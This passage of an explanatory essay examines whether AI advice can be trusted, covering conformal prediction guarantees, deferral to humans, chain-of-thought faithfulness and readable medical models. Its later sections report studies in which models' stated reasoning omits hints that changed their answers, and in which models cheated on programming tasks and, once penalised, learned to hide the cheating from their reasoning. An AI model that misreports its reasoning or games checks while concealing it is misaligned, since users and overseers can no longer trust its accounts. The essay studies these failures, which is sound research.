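Scoring also discourages models from asking questions, since Kalai and colleagues note that a request for clarification earns nothing on most benchmarks, just like "I don't know". Their proposal has only three categories (right, wrong and declined), so it could teach a model when to decline to answer, but it has no separate reward for asking a good question. They also concede that their definition of an error does not cover hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines.

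A chatbot that asked about everything would be tiresome, so it needs some way to choose its questions. The confidence score is not much help, since a score of 96% suggests that no question is needed. A better test is whether a plausible reply would change the advice. Developers could adapt Vardi and Sedoc's narrowing test so that, before answering, the chatbot tries its recommendation on several more specific versions of the user's situation and asks about any detail that reverses it. This would still depend on generating the right versions, but a general question such as "Do you take any other medicines?" could uncover the warfarin even if none of the versions included it.

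## Can error rates be guaranteed without opening the black box?

A confidence score is more useful if it comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, can provide one for almost any model. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the method guarantees the set's coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the right answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how the model works or whether it is accurate.

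### From scores to sets

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives a probability to each of four levels of urgency, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The hospital wants sets that contain the right level 90% of the time:

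1. **Collect calibration cases.** The hospital takes 999 patients who were not in the model's training data and whose right level doctors have established.
2. **Score each case.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right level, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. **Find the threshold.** With n cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), counting from the smallest and rounding up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
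4. **Build a set for each new patient.** The set includes every level whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every level with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 2% for A, 8% for B, 55% for C and 35% for D, the set is {C, D}. If it gives a patient a 96% probability for D, the set contains only D.

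To see why this works, suppose the new patient's score for her right level is ranked with the 999 others. The hospital cannot calculate this score yet, but if nothing sets her apart from the other patients, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. In 900 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so her set contains the right level.

This argument does not depend on the model, so it applies to opaque models too. The guarantee would hold even if the model's probabilities were random numbers, but the sets would then be too large and arbitrary to be useful.

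The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but the cases probably don't if a hospital calibrates its system in summer and uses it in flu season. The 90% coverage is also an average over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates find that with about 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage from any one sample is typically between 88% and 92%.

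### Right on average

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, they contain it in 855 + 45 = 900 cases, or exactly 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's statements could even be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else.

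Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, found a milder version of this imbalance. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the first day's intensive care notes for patients with acute kidney failure, and asked whether each patient would die in hospital. Their prediction sets included the true outcome for 90.4% of patients, just above the 90% target, but the rate was 99.7% for patients who died and only 81.1% for those who survived.

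Two-thirds of the sets (67.1%) contained both death and survival, so they were certain to be right but gave the doctor no information. All the errors were therefore in the other 32.9%, which each contained only one outcome. Since 9.6% of all sets were wrong, the error rate among these single-outcome sets was 29% (9.6/32.9), nearly three times the 10% a doctor might expect from a 90% guarantee.

The researchers had also balanced their data so that patients who died made up half of it, compared with 19% of the original group. If coverage for each outcome stayed the same, overall coverage in the original group would be only about 85%.

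### Why no method can promise it to everyone

Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a proof, by Vovk in 2012 and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without further assumptions. The proof applies to numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower someone's blood pressure, based on measurements so fine that no two patients match exactly.

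The data then contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Even if everyone who closely resembles her responded the same way, a method that assumes nothing cannot rule out that she will respond completely differently. To guarantee 95% coverage for her whatever the truth is, it has to allow for practically any response. The proof shows that its prediction intervals must have infinite average length.

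Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, the 0.5% of patients with wrong intervals would be at most 5% of its members. But 99.5% intervals are generally much wider than 95% ones, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

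Covering every subgroup is difficult because that includes subgroups nobody would think of. If every patient is unique, one possible subgroup consists of exactly the patients with the most extreme responses. The method must also cover 95% of that subgroup, so its intervals must be wide enough for extreme responses.

Statisticians can avoid these results by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. With enough data, coverage for each individual then approaches the target. The assumption is often reasonable for blood pressure but doubtful for a chatbot's advice, because two messages may be identical except for the word "warfarin" and still need opposite answers.

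Even a guarantee for each exact message would not protect a woman who doesn't mention that she takes warfarin. In the earlier example, four of the 100 people who send the same message take warfarin. A set containing only "yes" is right for the other 96, so it meets a 90% target despite being wrong for those four.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

A hospital can still guarantee coverage for groups that it names in advance by calculating a separate threshold for each, but this takes a lot of data. A group needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every answer. For coverage reliably close to 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases. If 4% of patients take blood thinners, a hospital needs about 25,000 patients to find 1,000 who do.

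Groups may also overlap, as they do for the 72-year-old with back pain, and each may have a different threshold. Barber and colleagues propose using the highest threshold of any listed group the patient belongs to. This protects all the groups, but it makes many sets larger than they need to be.

Multicalibration handles overlapping groups differently, by correcting the model's probabilities. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, which may be very long. Apart from a small share of exceptions, each group S and each predicted probability v must satisfy:

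|average of p\* among members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ ε

Here p\* is a person's true probability given the available information, and ε is the tolerated gap. Their algorithm looks for a group and a prediction that break the rule. Suppose that people on blood thinners whom the model gives a 20% risk of bleeding actually bleed 35% of the time. The algorithm raises their predictions by 15 percentage points and searches again. It resembles Roth and colleagues' method for reconciling two models, but it looks for errors in listed groups rather than disagreements between models. The corrections need not reduce accuracy, and large ones improve it.

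Up to a constant, the number of cases their method needs is:

log(number of groups) / (ε^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Extra groups are cheap, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the requirement. Precision is expensive, because halving ε multiplies it by about 45. Later work has improved on this for a different measure of error. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) cites a result that the requirement grows roughly with the cube of 1/ε, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a heavy data requirement remains even when the list of groups is short.

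*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to scores that predict whether a language model's answer has a fault, such as an invented fact. If medicine is on the list of topics, the scores are right on average across medical questions, but they could still be badly wrong about drug interactions unless those are also on the list. Somebody has to choose the groups, so the reference class problem remains.

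### Declining and deferring

A system can also lower its error rate by answering only when it is confident and passing other cases to a human. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. The more cases a system declines, the fewer errors it should make in the rest. (Papers on this subject, such as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), call the share of questions answered "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a set.)

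Shrestha and Kim measured this trade-off in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026). They had two language models extract findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports and compared the results with physicians' annotations. They used half the extracted items to choose a confidence threshold and tested it on the other half. Items below the threshold would go to a human.

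| Error rate allowed | GPT-4.1: sent to a human | GPT-4.1: errors in the rest | Llama 4 Maverick: sent to a human | Llama 4 Maverick: errors in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| 10% | 59.3% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 41.7% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

Both models exceeded the 10% limit, although the paper describes the limit as guaranteed. This is probably because Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest threshold that met the limit on the calibration items, which leaves no margin for chance variation. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a safer procedure that starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it only while a cautious upper estimate of the error rate stays within the limit.

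Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any system must decline:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate when the system answers everything and α is the target. With an error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, it must decline at least 15.6%. If it declined only wrong answers, 100 cases would leave 84.4 answers, of which 8.4 would be wrong.

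No real confidence score separates right from wrong answers that well. By this formula, GPT-4.1 could have met the 10% target on the X-ray reports by declining about 11% of items, and Llama 4 Maverick by declining about 6%. They declined 59% and 20% and still missed the target. A poor score can make declining almost pointless. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one method reduced errors from 21% to 13% by answering only the 80% of cases it was most certain about. With a score based on agreement between repeated answers, declining discarded roughly as many right answers as wrong ones.

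Pooled results can also hide the cases that most need human review. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract facts from 1,000 American drug labels. Only 2.3% of the items were wrong, so a 5% error limit required no human review. When they set a separate threshold for each section of the labels, humans had to review 41.5% of the items about who should not take the drug and 59.8% of those about drug interactions, where a warning about warfarin would normally appear. They also had to review every item about use in children, where the model's accuracy was 74.3%.

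A guarantee of this kind covers only the items the system answers. If a reviewer got 5% of the deferred X-ray items wrong, GPT-4.1 and the reviewer together would have an error rate of about 8% (0.407 × 12.4% + 0.593 × 5%). But the deferred items tend to be harder, so the reviewer might do worse on them than usual.

### When the cases or the settings change

All these guarantees can fail under distribution shift, when the cases a system handles differ from those used to calibrate it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system for diagnosing diseases from scans. Half of its calibration cases are infants and half are adults, but only 5% of its real patients are infants. A hospital using it can correct for this by giving each infant's score a weight of 0.1 (5% divided by 50%) and each adult's a weight of 1.9 (95% divided by 50%). After weighting, 1,000 calibration cases provide only about as much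 information as 552 unweighted ones.

This works only if the hospital knows how the mix of patients has changed, and if the right diagnosis for a given scan has not. It also can't give weight to a kind of patient who is missing from the calibration data. For language models, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) bases the weights on how similar the questions are in meaning. On a multiple-choice test, this method gave better coverage than the standard one when the subject changed.

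Without a correction, coverage can fall sharply. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. On patients from a different source, coverage fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and were wrong about roughly three-quarters of them. The paper recommends using such a fall in coverage as an alarm. But a hospital can measure coverage only once it knows the correct answers, and doctors may have already acted on the models' errors by then.

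Kotte applied thresholds for declining to answer, set on one collection of questions, to another collection in 16 cases where the models' error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among the answers given was still above the target. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not fix this. A stricter monitor, which was given the right answer to every question, correctly certified none of the 16 cases.

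A guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the settings used to run eight language models, such as how randomly the models choose words and how coarsely their weights are rounded. They found that tests with the same settings for calibration and use can substantially overstate the coverage users get when the settings differ. A company that runs a chatbot can change such settings without telling anyone, and an outsider's guarantee would then no longer apply.

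### Free text and open questions

Most of these methods assume a short list of possible answers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that a chatbot's reply could instead be any of an effectively infinite number of texts, many of which mean the same thing. Researchers avoid this problem by splitting a reply into separate claims and deleting those with confidence scores below a threshold. They choose the threshold so that, for example, 90% of the shortened replies contain no false claims.

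Someone first has to mark the claims in the calibration replies as right or wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data marked this way for medical questions. Shrestha and Kim had another language model, GPT-5 mini, mark the claims for the drug labels, so their thresholds there control disagreement with GPT-5 mini.

Deleting claims can also make advice worse. Suppose a chatbot replies that ibuprofen is suitable for most people with a sore back, and that people who take warfarin should avoid it. Both claims are true. If the warning has a lower confidence score, the method may delete it. The shortened reply would still count as a success because it contains nothing false.

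When nobody knows the right answer, the hospital's second step fails, because there is nothing to score. A developer could use experts' choices instead and guarantee that the set contains the experts' preferred option 90% of the time. That might be useful in a disputed medical case, where {C, D} is arguably a more honest answer than either letter alone. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to take a job in another city, because the experts would first have to know what that person wants from the move.

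## Do the reasons the system gives show what drove its advice?

A user can also ask the system for its reasons. Suppose a 72-year-old woman who takes warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the chatbot replies that she should avoid it because of her age. This reason is plausible, since ibuprofen causes more stomach bleeding in older people. But it is faithful only if her age caused the advice. If the warfarin was the cause, the advice is right but the reason is misleading. She might tell her 45-year-old sister, who also takes warfarin, that she is young enough to take ibuprofen.

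Faithful reasons would be useful because they would show a user which details of her case changed the advice. But she cannot tell whether a plausible reason is faithful just by reading it.

### Scores for each fact

Researchers first worked on this problem for models that make predictions from a list of facts, such as a hospital's risk score. The best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Both are post hoc, meaning they explain a prediction after it is made. They run the model on altered versions of the case and score each fact's contribution to the prediction.

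LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for the altered versions, giving the most weight to those closest to the original. SHAP uses Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk of bleeding for people who take neither drug, 3% for ibuprofen alone, 5% for warfarin alone and 15% for both. For someone who takes both, warfarin adds 4 percentage points if SHAP adds it first and 12 if it adds it second, so its score is the average, 8. Ibuprofen adds 2 or 10, so its score is 6. The two scores add up to the 14-point difference between 1% and 15%. If LIME uses only the closest alternatives, in which the patient stops one of the drugs, it gives warfarin 12 and ibuprofen 10. Both calculations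 are correct, but they differ because the drugs interact, and SHAP averages over all the orders while LIME describes small changes to this particular case.

Both methods can also miss the feature that drove a decision. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that used race to judge real defendants but switched to an irrelevant feature for the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations often hid the role of race. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) that even an accurate score identifies an influential fact without showing what the model has learned about it.

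### Reasons in ordinary language

Chatbots give their reasons in sentences. The chain of thought that many of them write first often improves the answer and looks like a record of how the model reached it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three conditions that a faithful chain of thought must meet. P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer:

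- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Someone who read only the reasoning could tell what the answer would be.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once we know the reasoning, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C. If we changed the reasoning, the answer would change.

A chain of thought that cites only the woman's age fails the completeness condition if her mention of warfarin also affected the answer directly.

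Researchers usually look for such failures with the hint test. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results on this question. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations justified the chosen answers and never mentioned the pattern.

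In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the Anthropic study to 12 open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3.5-27B, QwQ-32B, MiniMax-M2.5, GPT-OSS-120B, ERNIE-4.5-21B, Nemotron-Nano-9B, Step-3.5-Flash, Seed-1.6-Flash and two OLMo models. Each model answered 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects, with and without hints. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer and that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

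Hints in the text changed the answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

The reasoning acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 54% of those attributed to the professor and 36% of those about an earlier conversation. This is worrying for advice, because users are much more likely to mention someone's opinion than a stolen answer key.

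A user may also see only the final answer. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. However, final answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, so they may omit most of the reasoning along with the hint.

### Why the rates differ so much

Young also tried a second method, which accepted any chain of thought containing suitable keywords and had three other models judge the rest. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for hints about the professor rose from 54% to 97%. Nearly every chain of thought apparently mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often classified the reasoning as not depending on the professor's opinion.

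*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 20.7% across 11 models. But Mehta counted every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and did not mention the hint, a tag marking a different option as verified. The tag had no visible effect on the answer, so omitting it does not make the reasoning unfaithful.

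When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta infers that they had noticed the hints and left them out of their stated reasons. But the question implies that there was a hint, which Mehta acknowledges may have inflated the figure.

Asking for more openness did not work well either. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. An instruction to look for hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but the models also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none. The 68% may be too high, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted "I see no hints" as a report. In another experiment, the same instruction raised the share of wrong hints that the models followed from 29.5% to 53.2%.

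A single rate means little because results for the same model vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints 32% of the time in Mehta's study, 39% in Anthropic's, 59% in a 2025 study by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the judge. The studies used different hints, and the model may have changed between them. Their only common finding is that a hint can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

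### Removing the facts that the model cites

Tests with medical questions are a better guide to how these systems give advice. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When given a hint that simply stated a wrong answer, the models chose that answer for 74% to 85% of the questions. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

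The researchers also took the points that the model's reasoning relied on and deleted them from each question, one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with 150 questions and six models: GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and deleting a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

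One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini cited all of these. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features or the mother's substance use did not.

The test does not establish that the other 77% of the cited concepts played no part in the advice. Suppose a patient takes warfarin and also has a bleeding ulcer. Either is reason enough to avoid ibuprofen, so deleting one would leave the advice unchanged even if the chatbot had relied on both.

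This may also explain why deletions changed wrong answers almost twice as often as right ones (40% against 21%). An easy question may contain several clues to the right answer, and a model with low confidence in its answer may change it for almost any reason. Bolla and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini also cited DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that does not appear in the published summary of the question. Deleting it changed the answer too, so some of the changes may have been random.

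### Opposite answers from similar reasoning

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, looked at what happens to a model's reasoning when it gives opposite answers to the same question. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered factual questions after reading a document with a false answer. The last two were tested both with and without extended reasoning. In one version, a user presented the document as a source that contradicted the model's earlier answer. In another, the model had instructions to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

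In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the two chains of thought had an average similarity of 0.78. Pairs that reached the same answer scored 0.82, and texts about unrelated questions scored 0.14. For example, Claude twice described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one version it then went along with the document's claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected that claim. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed reliably more when its answer changed.

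Two explanations can be similar and still be faithful. Two replies about ibuprofen might share nine sentences about back pain and differ only in the sentence about warfarin that decided the advice. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". Those phrases may have contained the real reason, since the models had to choose between the document and what they had learned. The study is better evidence that a reader can infer little from a long, well-informed explanation about which answer will follow.

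### Which steps matter?

Even when the reasoning does help to produce the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model finish its reasoning many times from just before the step and from just after it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model will reach its original answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after it writes a. The difference, A(s, a), is the step's importance.

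In a geometry problem, one step suggested checking the problem setup for an error, and a later one suggested checking the coordinates of point A. The later step exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The earlier step did not change that chance, although the two steps look equally important.

Du and colleagues mostly studied mathematics problems and three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They asked Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best of these judges scored between a ninth and a sixth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. So the text gives some evidence of which steps mattered, but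 less when the model's answer is right.

A step with an importance of zero may still be necessary. If the model would have done the same calculation on every attempt, writing it down does not change how likely the final answer is.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only if someone has checked it by other means. They estimate that 22% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on it to explain how a model works.

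One argument for doubting a system's stated reasons is that a language model does many calculations in parallel, while its text has to give a single account in sequence. When researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it partly used memorised patterns for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, likewise found that concepts with a measurable effect on a model's answer did not always appear in its reasoning.

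*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The chain of thought would report the arguments correctly and omit only what prompted the search. It is fair to object that such an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false, but a patient would still want to know that the search began with a friend's remark.

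Another reply is that a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, in which case the text is part of the calculation. Results from Du and colleagues support this. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one important step, while responses to easier problems often contained none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect on what follows, also concludes that the text's role depends on how hard the task is.

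But everyday advice is often easy for a model. A current model can probably tell, without any written reasoning, whether someone on warfarin can take ibuprofen, because the question is standard. The reasons a model gives may therefore be least informative where most people would read them. A strong cue can have a similar effect. When Du and colleagues added an opinion to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with an important step fell from 58% to 15%.

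Defenders of chain of thought also point out that imperfect reasoning can still expose errors. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that models' reasoning often showed when they were cheating on programming tasks. One incriminating sentence is enough, even if the reasoning is incomplete. Similarly, a patient who reads in the reasoning that she takes no other medicines can see that the chatbot has missed her warfarin, whatever else influenced the advice.

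This benefit depends on how developers train the model. When Baker and colleagues used training to penalise reasoning that revealed cheating, the models learned to cheat without revealing it. In one method, Jia and colleagues blocked the direct route from the prompt to the answer while updating the model, so that training favoured answers that depended on the chain of thought. In small models, this made the use of hints and other shortcuts more visible in the text.

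Barez and colleagues defend demanding more of a chatbot than of people, who also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. They argue that we can cross-examine people and check their reasons against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without any such check.

### When the reason cites the wrong detail

A hint test works because researchers know which hint they planted, but in ordinary use nobody knows which details should appear in the reasoning. The models in the MedPerturb study gave different advice because of a patient's gender or writing style, and a model that always acknowledged a professor's opinion might still change its advice for such reasons without mentioning them. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a low rate of acknowledgement as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but do not treat a high rate as proof that the reasoning is faithful.

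Pres and colleagues describe a test that does not need a planted cue. Researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. The 72-year-old woman could try a rough version by changing her age to 45 in her question and keeping the warfarin. If the chatbot still advises against ibuprofen, her age was not needed for that advice. She could then restore her age and leave out the warfarin. If the chatbot now approves ibuprofen, the warfarin mattered and the stated reason was incomplete at best. As with any counterfactual test, she would have to ask each version several times.

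The same method could help explain ChatGPT Health's failures on the asthma case. The chatbot's explanations often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not vary that detail. If removing it made the chatbot recommend emergency care, developers would have good evidence of what to correct. If the advice stayed the same, they would have to look for another cause.

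Advice can be right even when the reason given for it is unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that answers with less faithful reasoning tended to be more uncertain, but found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. The reason itself can also be true even if it didn't influence the model. If a chatbot tells the woman that taking warfarin and ibuprofen together can cause serious bleeding, a pharmacist can confirm it without knowing how the chatbot works.

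## Does seeing inside the model settle whether its advice is sound?

People who can see how a model reaches its recommendations don't have to rely on the explanations it generates. Some models can be inspected this way, and the best-known example comes from medicine.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one group of patients, a neural network scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

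They did so because of a third method, which produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, which was true in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed care.

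The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern as this rule, although nobody had seen it there. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, and were more worried about dangerous patterns that had not shown up in the rules. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, and the network might have rated them as low-risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could change its single weight for asthma by hand.

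### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues later returned to these data with an additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's chance of dying and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts.

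The baseline was about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 added about 0.35 points, which raised the risk to 14%. If having asthma subtracted 0.3 points, an 86-year-old's risk would fall back to 10%. A doctor looking at the asthma graph would see that it pointed the wrong way. Deleting the graph would restore the 14%, and redrawing it to add 0.3 points would give 17.5%.

The model had only 56 graphs, so a doctor could look at all of them. The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The original project had missed both. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The people who compiled the data had apparently entered zero for any normal rate.

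Reading the graphs was not enough to judge them, because it took medical knowledge to see that the asthma graph was dangerous and knowledge of hospital practice to explain it. The data also can't show how much to correct the curve, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn against treating the curves as evidence of cause. The predicted risk jumps at age 67, for example, and they could not tell whether the jump came from retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

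Large models are also harder to check. A similar model for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital had more than 4,000 graphs. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing a doctor the few that matter most for each patient, but a mistake in one of the others could go unnoticed for years.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which.

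An explanation can also match a model's predictions while citing facts the model didn't use. Suppose a model uses defendants' age and criminal history to predict whether they will reoffend. Both are correlated with race in American court data, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions.

People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS, the program that American courts use, does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could read the model, they would know to consider it themselves. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If staff mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes is equally accurate.

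Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns. Caruana and colleagues' results support this. Their additive model scored 0.858 on the pneumonia data, while random forests, an opaque method, scored 0.846. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a modern additive model scored 0.8430 and the best opaque model listed scored 0.8440.

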